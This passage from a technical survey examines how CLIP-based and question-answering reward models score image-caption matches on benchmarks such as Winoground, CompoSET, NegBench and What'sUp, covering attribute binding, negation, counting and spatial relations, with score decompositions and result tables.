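All three preference-trained rewards were below chance on Winoground's group score. VQAScore was above chance even with InstructBLIP, a publicly available question-answering model not trained for this purpose. All of these metrics do better on EqBen, but they rank in the same order. Lin and colleagues consider Winoground's captions structurally more demanding than EqBen's.

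These results bear on whether preference training strengthens or weakens binding. PickScore and HPS v2 both start from CLIP-H, a large version of CLIP. Delisle and Perona report that a public CLIP-H model had a Winoground group score of 10.5%, or 42 of 400 items, compared with 27 items for PickScore and 16 for HPS v2. Different groups ran the two tests, and the gap for PickScore is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. Still, there is no sign that preference training improved binding in these models.

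Preference-trained rewards may fail on some Winoground examples because the material is unfamiliar. They learned mostly from generated images and users' prompts, while Winoground consists of stock photographs with sometimes peculiar captions.

### How a score can be worse than guessing

Thrush and colleagues found that models did worst when both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background. Most models had a group score of zero on these items. They suggested that these models were picking the same image for both captions, or the same caption for both images.

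A little algebra shows how this works. Any four scores can be written in exactly one way as

s(I, T) = m + a + b + c
s(I, T′) = m + a − b − c
s(I′, T) = m − a + b − c
s(I′, T′) = m − a − b + c

Here m is the average. The number a is the advantage that image I has under both captions, perhaps because it is sharper. The number b is the advantage that caption T has with both images, perhaps because it is a more usual sentence. Only c depends on which caption goes with which image, and it is positive when the correct combinations score higher than the wrong ones on balance. Subtracting the lines from one another gives

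text score correct: c > |b|
image score correct: c > |a|
group score correct: c > |a| and c > |b|

If a reward is the sum of an image term and a caption term, then c = 0 and the reward gets no item right. If c is positive but small, the reward still fails whenever one image or one caption has an advantage larger than c. For independent random scores with a normal distribution, a, b and c have the same spread, so c is the largest in size a third of the time and positive in half of those cases, which again gives a 1/6 chance of getting an item right. A model falls below chance when the advantages it gives particular images and captions are typically larger than its response to the match between them.

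Suppose that a reward gives a well-lit picture of a red cube and a blue sphere 0.34 for the correct prompt and 0.33 for the prompt with the colors swapped. It gives a dull picture of a blue cube and a red sphere 0.28 for the first prompt and 0.29 for the second. Each picture scores higher with its own prompt, so the text score is correct. But the well-lit picture scores higher than the dull one under both prompts, because the effect of the picture itself (a = 0.025) is larger than the effect of matching the picture to the prompt (c = 0.005).

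CLIP's behaviour on What'sUp, a benchmark of spatial relations, is a clear case of a large b. In Delisle and Perona's analysis, CLIP chose "on" over "under" for 92.2% of the images where "on" was right, but chose "under" for only 22.3% of the images where "under" was right. For "left of" and "right of", the figures were 90.7% and 11.2%. Averaged over all the prepositions, CLIP's accuracy was 51.2%, about what guessing would give, but its group score was 1.2%.

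For a reward that ranks or trains image generators, a matters more than b, because the reward compares images under a single prompt and any advantage of the prompt cancels out. The prompt's advantage also cancels in the training loss of PickScore and ImageReward, so nothing in preference training keeps b small. Part of HPS v2's very low text score may therefore be harmless. The image score is the relevant measure, and all three preference-trained rewards scored well below 25% on it.

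The image score also limits how often each model can have chosen the right picture. When an item fails, at most one of its two captions got the right image, so if p is the image score, the share of correct choices is at most (1 + p)/2. That is 53.9% for HPS v2, 56.3% for PickScore and 57.7% for ImageReward, where chance is 50%. The contrast between choosing captions and choosing images is especially clear for ImageReward, which has a text score of 42.8%. It responds to the match between caption and image well enough to choose captions, but not well enough to outweigh its tendency to score some images higher whatever the caption.

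### One image and two captions

Many benchmarks, such as ARO, have only one image per item, which makes them much easier to build at scale. In ARO, a program takes a caption such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and swaps the adjectives to get "the open cat and the crouched door". The model has to score the photograph's true caption higher than the swapped one.

With one image, the model succeeds if b + c > 0. Because b doesn't depend on the image, the model can succeed with c = 0 as long as b favours the true caption. For example, "open cat" is an implausible phrase, so a model that had learned only which sentences are plausible would choose correctly without using the image. SugarCrepe's creators identified this problem in earlier benchmarks whose captions were altered by a program. According to Delisle and Perona, they responded with more fluent alterations, adversarial refinement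 and human filtering, so that the wrong caption would sound plausible. This removes much of the bias, but adding a second image that matches the other caption removes it by design, because a preference for one caption then causes an error on the other image.

In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) report SugarCrepe results separately for each kind of alteration. Their metric, also called BEiTScore, processes image and caption together in a fairly small network of about 675 million parameters. They trained it first to tell true captions from altered ones and then to predict human ratings. Chance accuracy is 50% in every row.

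| Alteration | CLIPScore | VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 | BEiTScore | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object replaced | 93.6 | 97.6 | 93.8 | 100 |
| One attribute replaced | 82.6 | 94.5 | 89.0 | 99 |
| One relation replaced | 69.1 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 99 |
| Two attributes swapped | 68.0 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 99 |
| Two objects swapped | 61.2 | 82.9 | 88.6 | 99 |

CLIPScore does nearly as well as the other scores when the wrong caption names an object that isn't in the image, an error that a bag of words could also detect. It drops by more than 25 points when the wrong caption has the same words in a different arrangement. The two scores that combine image and text before producing a number drop much less.

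BEiTScore reached a group score of 34.5% on Winoground, and 27.0% without the first stage of training. Its agreement with human ratings was almost the same either way, so ratings of ordinary captions evidently contain few cases where word order decides the answer.

### Items that need more than composition

A model could understand word order and still fail Winoground for other reasons. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 items and found many that required something besides understanding word order. In some, the decisive object is small or blurred. Others have awkward captions or highly unusual images, or require general knowledge, such as whether a lizard is cold-blooded. In still others, one caption fits both photographs, so only someone who sees both captions and both photographs can tell which match was intended. In the human baseline, for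 example, all ten crowd workers accepted both pictures for "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them".

Another group of pairs is too easy because the two captions are not really rearrangements of the same meaning. For example, "fishing for compliments" is an idiom, and a bag-of-words model that can recognise it can match it with a picture without using grammar.

After removing everything with such a tag, Diwan and colleagues were left with 171 items that test composition directly. If the other difficulties explained CLIP's poor results, it should have done well on these items, but it did much worse on them than on the idiom-like items, the only category where it beat chance on all three scores. The objection therefore makes Winoground's overall percentage less useful as a measure of composition, particularly for strong models whose remaining errors may come from blurry photographs,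 but it does not explain CLIP's poor results.

To make the task easier for the models, Diwan and colleagues also reworded the captions so that the two in each pair no longer used exactly the same words. The reworded captions were easy to separate in the models' text representations, but the models were no better at matching them with the images. The researchers concluded that the difficulty was in combining text and image information, which agrees with later probing results for CLIP.

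### Changing one thing in the picture

Delisle and Perona raise the opposite problem. Winoground's paired photographs usually come from different scenes, and in benchmarks of this type about 97% of pixels differ between the two images, so a model might match captions to images by setting or style. For CompoSET, they used an image generator to make 80 crowded, realistic scenes and then edit one thing at a time, such as the colour of a tin. One of them checked every result by hand. This gave 1,776 items in which 8% of pixels differ on average.

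All 22 dual encoders tested had group scores below 16.7%. A version of SigLIP 2 scored highest, at 13.9%. It had scored 49.5% on a benchmark with separately generated images.

Their most useful comparison is between two kinds of colour edit. In the first, one object changes colour, so the captions differ by a word and a bag-of-words model can distinguish them. In the second, two objects exchange colours, so the captions contain the same words. Group scores ranged from 17.2% to 52.4% on the first kind, but 21 of the 22 models scored 5.8% or less on the second. The exception, at 18.6%, was DreamLIP, a model trained on long, detailed image descriptions. This fits Gurung and colleagues' finding that binding depends on how fully captions describe their images.

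Delisle and Perona interpret scores this far below chance as evidence that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours, but the scores alone do not support that. A model that ignored the assignment completely would have c = 0 and a group score of zero. A model that slightly favoured the right assignment would also have a group score of zero if it favoured one of the images more strongly. To show a preference for the wrong assignment, one would have to show that c is usually negative.

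The scenes also contain about 21 detectable objects on average, compared with 5 in Winoground. CLIP's image vectors hold less binding information as objects are added, so the low scores probably reflect this crowding as well as the closer match between images.

### Does the group score hide ability?

Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, argue that the group score is too strict and makes models look worse than they are. They replace it with a rule they call GroupMatch. There are two ways to pair two images with two captions, and the model is correct if the right pairing has the higher total:

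s(I, T) + s(I′, T′) > s(I, T′) + s(I′, T)

In the notation above, a and b cancel, so the condition becomes c > 0. The model's response to the match must be positive, but it no longer has to be larger than the other terms.

Scores are much higher under this rule. On Winoground, a small CLIP model rose from 7.25% to 60.0%, SigLIP from 10.25% to 67.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 69.75% to 91.38%. On ColorSwap, whose items swap the colours of objects, the same CLIP model rose from 12.0% to 77.67%.

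Much of the rise comes from the GroupMatch rule, because guessing now succeeds half the time, and CLIP's 60.0% is ten points above that. Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's result as the first to surpass people, but the human figure of 85.5% comes from the stricter group score. Every item that passes the group score also passes GroupMatch, so people would score at least 85.5% under GroupMatch, and most likely more.

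Zhu and colleagues reply that a model can turn its GroupMatch result into an ordinary group score. The model picks the higher-scoring pairing for each test item, and further training on those pairings raises their scores until the four inequalities hold. Their full method, Test-Time Matching, repeats this in rounds, starting with the pairings that win by the widest margin and gradually adding closer ones. It brought SigLIP to 72.5% on Winoground without using the correct answers. But it relies on knowing that each image in a group matches exactly one caption, which is information about how the test was built.

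The argument is convincing about what the models represent, at least for colour. A CLIP model whose c has the right sign in 77.67% of ColorSwap items is not a pure bag of words. But the argument doesn't justify using these models as rewards, because a generator's user supplies only one prompt. The image term a does not cancel when s(I, T) is compared with s(I′, T), so a prettier picture can still score higher even if it matches the prompt less well.

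The algebra suggests a partial remedy, which is to score each image against a swapped version of the prompt as well and subtract that score from the original. This would cancel a, and the correct image would score higher whenever c > 0. However, the system would have to write a suitable swapped prompt each time, and for Winoground's captions a small CLIP model would still choose correctly only about 60% of the time.

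### Training on swapped captions

Training on altered captions, as was done for NegCLIP, can raise scores on these benchmarks, but it can also teach a model that any change to a caption makes it wrong. Benchmarks in which every altered caption is wrong would not reveal this. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds hard positives, which are reworded captions that keep the original meaning.

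Kamath and colleagues made two kinds of hard positives, which are reworded captions that are still true. For replaced words, the original might be "cutting board next to pan", the wrong caption "cutting board far from pan" and the hard positive "cutting board near pan". For swaps, they used ARO's cat and door example, with "the open door and the crouched cat" as the hard positive. A model has to score both true captions above the wrong one, which random scores would do a third of the time. They also counted how often a model scored one true caption above the wrong one and the other below it, and called this brittleness.

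| Model | Replaced words: original beats wrong | Replaced words: both beat wrong | Replaced words: brittleness | Swaps: original beats wrong | Swaps: both beat wrong | Swaps: brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 23.2 | 60.5 | 49.6 | 21.7 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 21.5 | 70.9 | 56.7 | 26.4 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 40.1 | 72.0 | 61.1 | 21.6 |
| Trained on both kinds of rewording | 69.0 | 58.0 | 16.9 | 73.2 | 61.1 | 22.9 |
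| People | 97 | 97 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

DAC-LLM, whose training included captions with replaced words, is the worst case of this problem. Its apparent 26-point lead over CLIP on replaced words shrinks to about two points when the paraphrase is also counted. Its average scores were 0.160 for the original caption, 0.134 for the wrong one and 0.131 for the paraphrase, so changing the meaning lowered the score by 0.026 and rewording alone lowered it by 0.029. On these averages, it fails the requirement that a change of meaning should move a reward more than a change of wording does.

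Swapped captions did far less damage. NegCLIP became somewhat more brittle on swaps, but it got both true captions right more often than CLIP (56.7% vs. 49.6%). So training on swaps produced a real improvement, though smaller than the usual benchmarks suggest, and did not make the model reject correct paraphrases in general.

Kamath and colleagues tried to fix this by training on wrong captions and hard positives together. For replaced words, the average scores became 0.232, 0.220 and 0.231, which is the desired pattern. However, robustness to one kind of rewording did not carry over to the other, and the model still performed far worse than people.

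Getting better at choosing between captions also doesn't necessarily make a model better at choosing between images, which is mostly what a reward has to do. NegCLIP scored almost five points higher than the CLIP model it started from on SugarCrepe, but only half a point higher on Winoground's group score and 2.6 points higher on CompoSET (7.0%, up from 4.4%). When a system ranks several images under one prompt, the wording stays the same, so oversensitivity to wording would do less harm than when the system filters image-caption pairs by a fixed threshold. DAC-LLM gave even the original captions much lower scores than CLIP did, so a threshold chosen for CLIP would discard many good pairs.

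### Where judge models stand

Machines have come much closer to human performance on Winoground since 2022, but dual encoders have contributed little to that progress. The best dual encoder in Delisle and Perona's October 2026 comparison scored 15.2%, still below chance. VQAScore with CLIP-FlanT5 scored 46.0% when Lin and colleagues introduced it and 44.8% when Gomes and colleagues reran it in 2026. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the judge models VIEScore and GPT4-Eval scored 34.5% and 36.3%. GPT-4 with vision, the model behind both, reached 58.75% with more elaborate prompting. That is the best earlier result that Zhu and colleagues cite.

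GPT-4.1's 69.75% is much closer to the human 85.5%. Zhu and colleagues got it by using GPT-4.1 as the question-answering model in VQAScore, which requires the probability of the answer "yes". GPT-5 did not provide such probabilities in September 2025, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the figure is best taken as a lower bound on what judge models can now do. On ColorSwap, GPT-4.1 scored 91.08% under the ordinary group score, which leaves little doubt that a strong multimodal model can tell which object has which colour in a simple scene.

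Researchers often test models that don't provide such probabilities by showing them two candidates and asking which one matches. *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science* (2025) cautions that these results are not quite comparable with the original scores, which are slightly harder to pass because the model never sees the alternatives side by side. The chance level for this method is 6.3%, because four independent guesses are all correct one time in sixteen, but that figure is wrong for scored combinations.

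Delisle and Perona used this method on 200 CompoSET items. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 42.5% of the groups right, about three times the best dual encoder's result. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got 13.0%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 12.0%. The order of the candidates greatly affected accuracy. When Gemini had to choose between two images, it was right 76.5% of the time if the correct one came first and 30.0% if it came second. Delisle and Perona therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

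## Tests of negation, counting and spatial relations

A reward that adds up evidence word by word can't distinguish three dogs from four, or a cat to the left of a dog from a cat to its right. It should do worse than chance on negation, because including the excluded object in the image raises the score.

### Negation in dual encoders

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle negation with NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples in 18 task variations. The examples include photographs, video clips and chest X-rays.

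One image search task adds a true statement to an ordinary caption, saying that some object is absent, and measures how often the right image appears in the top five results. The researchers chose absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, such as a fork in a kitchen scene. Three CLIP models lost between 6.8 and 7.7 points on COCO photographs. The loss was probably this small because the rest of the caption still described the right image. On synthetic images made in pairs that differ by one object, NegCLIP lost 23.0 points, and ConCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on negation, lost 18.0.

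In the other main task, the model must choose the correct description of an image from four. Most models scored at or just above the 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 39%. These averages combine very different results. On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct description stated what the image contained, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing.

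One of the benchmark's examples shows how accuracy can fall so far below chance. The photograph shows a motorbike and no person. The correct answer is "There is no person in this image", and one wrong answer is "This image does not feature a motorbike". If a model ignores "no" and "not", the sentence about the motorbike fits best, because the motorbike is there.

Larger CLIP models did no better, and neither did SigLIP or AIMV2, two newer dual encoders. A CLIP-H model, the same size as the one PickScore and HPS v2 start from, scored between 32% and 38% on three image sets.

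Alhamoud and colleagues also plotted the vectors of captions that said an object was present or absent, in 24 different wordings each. CLIP's vectors for affirmative and negative captions overlapped. ConCLIP separated the two kinds but put all the negative captions in nearly the same place whatever the object, so its vectors for "no dog" and "no car" were almost the same. A text-only sentence encoder separated captions by both object and negation. But the plots show only the two directions in which the vectors vary most. The probes for attribute binding found information in CLIP's vectors that its score barely used, and the same could be true of negation.

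### Why captions rarely state what is absent

A caption can't list everything a photograph lacks, so people mention an absence when someone might have expected the thing to be there. A safety inspector searching for "construction sites with no barriers" has a reason to mention barriers, but the person who put a photograph of the site online most likely didn't have one.

*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in only 2.91 million of the 414 million captions (0.70%) in LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions used to train public CLIP models. Many of these negations had nothing to do with what the picture showed. The caption of a photograph of ribs promises that the cook will not fail, and another caption offers to explain how to change a car battery without losing settings. CLIP can learn to ignore "not" from such pairs.

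If missing data is the cause, adding data should help. Alhamoud and colleagues used a language model to write captions for about ten million web images that mentioned plausible but absent objects, with an object detector to check that they really were absent. They also wrote sets of four captions with one correct answer, and trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

L = α L(CLIP) + (1 − α) L(multiple choice)

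The first term is CLIP's usual loss over a batch of images and captions. The second raises the score of the correct caption over the three wrong ones for the same image. These are the results for CLIP on COCO:

| Further training | Search, ordinary captions | Search, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Original web captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
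| Negated captions | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| Negated captions and multiple choice | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |

The paper's headline result for search is a 10% gain in recall on negated queries, from 48.0 to 57.8. But further training on the original captions also raised recall by 6.5 points. Better evidence for training on negated captions is that it shrank the gap between ordinary and negated queries from 6.8 points to 0.7. The headline 28% gain in multiple choice is for NegCLIP, whose accuracy rose from 28.6% to 56.2%. It still got almost half of the answers wrong, even though its training questions had the same format as the test.

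Park and colleagues needed far less data for their model, NegationCLIP. They used 229,000 captions. Some mention plausible objects that were absent, and others are based on "no" answers to questions about photographs and also cover actions and attributes. They retrained only the text encoder, and accuracy at recognising ImageNet photographs stayed about the same.

Park and colleagues tested caption choice and image choice separately. In VALSE, the model is given one image and must decide whether a caption affirming an object or one denying it is correct. The largest standard CLIP model they tested improved from 66.9% to 79.6%. In NegRefCOCOg, which they created, the model is given one phrase containing a negation and must choose between two image crops showing objects of the same kind. The same model improved only from 57.3% to 63.0%, where chance is 50%. The second test is closer to what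 a reward does when it ranks images for a prompt, and the improvement on it was less than half as large.

They also found that the caption with a negation is always the wrong one in two older benchmarks, CREPE and CC-Neg. A model can therefore score well by rejecting any caption with "no" in it, without using the image.

*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that scarce data is only part of the problem and that how these models compare images and text also matters. NegationCLIP's results fit this view, since a better text encoder improved the choice of captions much more than the choice of images. They don't prove it, because 229,000 captions are very few compared with the 414 million in LAION-400M.

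### Negation in models that answer questions

LLaVA, a chat model, did much better than the CLIP models on NegBench's multiple-choice questions, although it gets its image features from a CLIP encoder. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the advantage comes from its language model, which was trained on ordinary text, where negation is common. If so, much of CLIP's problem would lie in its text encoder and in how it compares text with images. However, the test was easier for LLaVA in one respect, because it received all four descriptions at once, while CLIP scored each one separately.

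*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 question-answering models from seven families. GPT-4o turned existing questions about images into 7,379 negated ones, such as "Who did not write this book?", each with one right and one wrong answer. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% on the original questions to 72.7% on the negated ones, and the average drop was 29.7 points. People got 89% of a sample of 100 right, and most of their errors were on questions that required specialist knowledge.

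A simple calculation gives an idea of how often a model ignored the "not". Let p be its accuracy on the original questions and k the probability that it takes the negation into account. With two options, ignoring the negation turns right answers into wrong ones and wrong answers into right ones, so accuracy on the negated questions is

n = kp + (1 − k)(1 − p)

For Qwen2-VL-72B this gives k ≈ 0.77, so it would have ignored the negation in nearly a quarter of the questions. The formula also accounts for why, in some model families, accuracy on negated questions first fell and then rose as the models got larger. When k is below one half, n goes down as p goes up, because a model that ignores "not" gets more negated questions wrong the better it knows the answers to the original ones. Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern in the same way.

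An image prompt like "a table with no cup on it" is a more natural use of negation than a question like "Who did not write this book?" *NegT2IBench* (2026) is closer to how judge models are used on generated images. It compares the models' agreement with reference labels on positive and negated statements about an image. For Qwen3-VL-32B, agreement on colour was nearly the same for positive and negated statements (83.2 and 83.5), but agreement on comparisons between objects fell from 57.3 to 41.9 with negation. Negation therefore seems to have little effect on this model's agreement when the property is easy to check.

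Question-based scores can also fail on negation because of how they convert answers into a number. Suppose the question for the prompt "a table with no cup on it" is "Is there a cup?" and "yes" counts as success. A faithful image then loses points even if the question-answering model is perfect, because the correct answer is "no". *DEPICT* (2026) corrects this by comparing the answer from the image with the answer expected from the prompt alone, and gives more weight to questions that the prompt settles clearly. This raised accuracy on negation from 19% to 88%.

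*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) reports that generators often draw what the prompt excludes, so it is useful to score negation reliably.

### Counting in ordinary and unusual images

A number in a prompt usually means an exact count, but *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) lists other forms, including ranges ("between three and five"), vague amounts ("a few") and comparisons ("more apples than pears"). A surface reading gets the kind of object right and perhaps whether there is one or several.

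Dual encoders do very badly at this, as CLIP did on Miranda and colleagues' rendered scenes. Question-answering models do better but still make many mistakes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which these models counted objects in ordinary photographs with 20% to 48% accuracy, and did better with fewer than ten objects.

Vo and colleagues tested whether models count what is in an image or just give the usual answer. They used an image generator to add one leg to pictures of 91 animals and checked the results by hand. They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They then asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

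All five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) answered every question correctly on unaltered images. On altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05% overall and 2.12% for animals. The overall average would be about 11% without the optical illusions, where questions have only two possible answers and the models performed at chance. Of all answers, 75.70% were the ones that would have been correct for the usual version of the subject.

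This last figure is important because some of the tasks, such as counting the rows of a large game board, are hard in themselves. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. A model that just counted badly would give a variety of wrong numbers instead of repeating the usual number.

The errors probably don't come from the image encoders, since linear probes on the encoders of such models could count the legs with 95.26% accuracy. As with colours in CLIP, the information was available but the models didn't use it in their final answers. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that recognising the familiar subject triggers the familiar answer. Telling the models to check their answers or to rely only on the image hardly helped. Vo and colleagues found similar results for GPT-5 and Grok-4.

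Two studies found the same kind of error at a lower rate. In *CounterCount* (2026), the accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on ordinary images to 49.5% on altered ones, and in most errors the models again gave the usual count. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which covers more than counting, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 46.7% for GPT-5 and from 70.7% to 46.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Counting was among the subjects where models followed expectation most often.

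Suppose a user asks for "a dog with five legs", and a judge model has to choose between a picture with five legs and one with four. If the judge defaults to the usual number, it counts four legs in both pictures and gives both a low score. A system that discards images scoring below some threshold would then discard the faithful one. In a ranking, the two pictures would score nearly the same, so anything else the judge responds to could decide between them, including how natural the dog looks, which may well favor the four-legged one.

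The same error matters for ordinary prompts, because generators sometimes draw an extra leg or finger. Vo and colleagues asked the models whether an altered picture showed the usual version, for example "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about an animal with five. The correct answer was "no", and the models gave it only 25.11% of the time. VQAScore asks questions of much the same form, so it could easily give a malformed animal a high score if it used one of these models, though none of these studies tested that.

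### Spatial relations and the viewer's left

Spatial words can be turned into exact conditions on where objects are. Vatsa and colleagues do this for "a blue cube on a red sphere" by drawing a box around each object. Let (x, y) be the top left corner of a box, w its width and h its height, with y increasing downwards. Then the cube c is on the sphere s if

|y(c) + h(c) − y(s)| < ε, and the intervals [x(c), x(c) + w(c)] and [x(s), x(s) + w(s)] overlap

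The rule requires the bottom of the cube to be close to the top of the sphere, and the two to overlap from side to side. It works for a scene viewed from the side but fails for one viewed from above, because a mug on a table then lies inside the table's bounding box.

In ordinary photographs, a model can often guess the spatial relation between two objects just by recognizing them, since mugs, for example, are usually on tables. To prevent models from relying on this, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, took their own photographs for the What'sUp benchmark. It has 820 photographs in sets of four, each set showing the same two objects, such as a dog and a table, in four arrangements. For each photograph, the model must choose among four captions that differ only in the preposition. Two further tests use existing photographs from COCO and GQA, with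 two captions per photograph.

| Model | What'sUp | COCO photographs | GQA photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (small) | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| NegCLIP | 34.4 | 46.9 | 46.0 |
| BLIP (larger training set) | 30.4 | 49.3 | 49.0 |
| BLIP tuned to answer questions | 47.8 | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| XVLM tuned on COCO | 42.1 | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

The two best models in the table had training that the others lacked. One learned to answer questions about images, and the other, XVLM, learned from images in which the location of each named object was marked. Without such training, BLIP, the network from which ImageReward starts, scored close to chance.

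Kamath and colleagues also tested whether CLIP represents the difference between "on" and "under" the same way for different objects. They took the image vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under the table, and added the one for a bowl under the table. If the difference were the same for mugs and bowls, the result should be closest to the vector for a bowl on the table. This happened in 9% of cases. The same test with colours (a red mug minus a yellow mug plus a yellow bowl) worked in 61%. That is consistent with CLIP's trouble with attribute binding, because each image had only one coloured object and so no second colour to confuse it with.

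Captions are again part of the explanation. Common spatial prepositions appeared in only 0.2% of the captions in LAION-2B. Writers leave them out when the arrangement is unimportant or obvious, as with a house above water. Spatial terms are also ambiguous. "Left" can mean the left side of the picture or the left of a person in it, which is the picture's right side if the person faces the camera. "In front of" can mean nearer to the viewer or ahead of someone who is facing another way. Web captions follow no single convention, so they give a model contradictory training examples.

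This ambiguity also affects what counts as an error. What'sUp uses the viewer's perspective, and Vatsa and colleagues assume it unless the prompt specifies otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for "a cat to the left of a dog", but much less clearly so for "a man with a dog on his left", where many users would mean the man's own left. A reward may therefore be right to give a low score to a picture with the dog on the viewer's left.

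Kamath and colleagues saw no dramatic improvement from fine-tuning on captions with prepositions, or on captions with the prepositions swapped. Koishigarina and colleagues later had more success training their matrix on spatial captions. Modern judge models still do worse on relations than on colours. In *NegT2IBench*, Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement on positive statements was 83.2 for colour, 61.7 for direction and 53.2 for whether objects were near each other. When it gave one verdict on the whole prompt, these figures fell to 69.7, 47.9 and 38.2. Some researchers have responded by designing rewards for spatial relations, such as *SpatialReward* (2026).

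### From base models to rewards

Most of the models in these tests are the networks that rewards are built on, rather than the rewards themselves. The results for CLIP apply directly to CLIPScore, and those for question-answering models apply, with some caution, to judge models. For preference-trained rewards, the results describe only the networks before preference training. The tests of extra legs and altered logos included no preference-trained reward.

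*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) does test rewards directly. It gives the reward one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt, and checks which prompt scores higher. The tests cover attribute binding, spatial relations and counting up to ten, and popular reward models were unreliable on all three. For comparison, the researchers also used the vision-language model underneath HPSv3 as a reward without any preference training:

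r(x, c) = P(Yes | x, "Is this a good image of: c?")

where x is the image and c the prompt. HPSv3 did worse than this. Preference training had therefore damaged abilities that the base model already had. This agrees with the Winoground results for PickScore and HPS v2.

HPSv3 may lose less accuracy when it ranks images for the same prompt. A tendency to score one prompt higher than another regardless of the image can cause errors in this test, but it cancels out in such a ranking. Running the test with two images and one prompt would show how much of the loss remains.

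### Contrasting pairs for testing the scores

Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025), in *CROC*, tested the scores in both ways. Each test has an original prompt T, such as "a white sheep", a contrasting prompt T′, such as "a blue sheep", and images I and I′ made for them. A score M can then be checked by changing the image or by changing the text:

image-based: M(T, I) > M(T, I′)
text-based: M(T, I) > M(T′, I)

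They repeated both checks with the contrasting prompt as the correct one. This matters because contrasting prompts tend to be more unusual.

The larger of their two datasets has over a million pairs. Language models wrote the prompts from a list of 64 properties, 51 topics and 158 kinds of object, and two image generators drew five images for each prompt. Nobody checked every image, so the image-based test compares the best-scoring image from each side, in case some of the five are wrong. Leiter and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means always right. For image-based tests, this is twice the accuracy minus one. The results for prompts that differ in one property were:

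| Score | Choosing the image, original prompt | Choosing the image, contrasting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.456 | 0.372 |
| PickScore | 0.637 | 0.564 |
| BVQA | 0.641 | 0.603 |
| AlignScore | 0.700 | 0.659 |
| BLIP2-ITM | 0.706 | 0.684 |
| VQAScore | 0.720 | 0.733 |

AlignScore uses a dual encoder similar to CLIP, BLIP2-ITM is a network trained to tell matching from mismatched captions, and BVQA queries a question-answering model about parts of the prompt.

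PickScore chooses the right image 82% of the time for original prompts here, much better than on Winoground, probably because "white sheep" and "blue sheep" contain different words. Colour was the easiest category, with an average of 0.83, and layout was the hardest, with 0.28. PickScore's lead over CLIPScore is hard to attribute to preference training, because PickScore starts from a larger CLIP model than CLIPScore uses.

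In text-based tests, PickScore was at chance (0.004 for the original prompts and −0.034 for the contrasting ones), and most of the other scores were near or below chance.

The generated labels contain errors. On 380 pairs of a prompt and its images, three annotators from the research group scored 0.768 and 0.705 in the image-based tests, well below 1. VQAScore was not far behind, with 0.705 and 0.579 on the same pairs. The annotators disagreed most about "right of" and about whether things were close together.

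### Where the scores fail by category

The smaller dataset is more reliable. It has 280 pairs of prompts in eight difficult categories. Leiter and colleagues generated 56,000 images, and one person removed every image that didn't fit its prompt, which left fewer than half. Three people who then took the test scored 0.949.

The gap between types of score was much wider on these images. When choosing images, CLIPScore, AlignScore, BLIP2-ITM, PickScore and BVQA all averaged 0.4 or less, which means they were right at most 70% of the time. VQAScore and the other scores based on a question about the whole prompt averaged at least 0.7, which means they were right at least 85% of the time. When choosing texts, the gap was much smaller, and BLIP2-ITM reached 0.7.

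Negation separated the metrics most clearly. A typical pair of prompts is "a phoenix and a flag" and "a phoenix and no flag". On image-based negation, all five weaker metrics scored below 0.17, averaged over the two prompts in each pair. A metric that always rates the picture with the flag higher gets 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, which averages to 0. These results are therefore close to what the word-by-word sum would produce. For PickScore, they show that the failure occurs in a preference-trained reward itself, not just in the CLIP model behind it.

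Spatial relations and body parts were the hardest categories. BVQA was below zero on spatial relations, so it chose the wrong arrangement more often than the right one. On body parts, every open-source score failed in at least 24% of cases. In a typical body-parts pair, one prompt describes a hand with only its index finger coloured red, and the other describes a hand with only its ring finger coloured red. Both pictures contain both fingers and the colour red, so scoring them correctly again requires attribute binding (linking red to the right finger), with the added difficulty of telling fingers apart.

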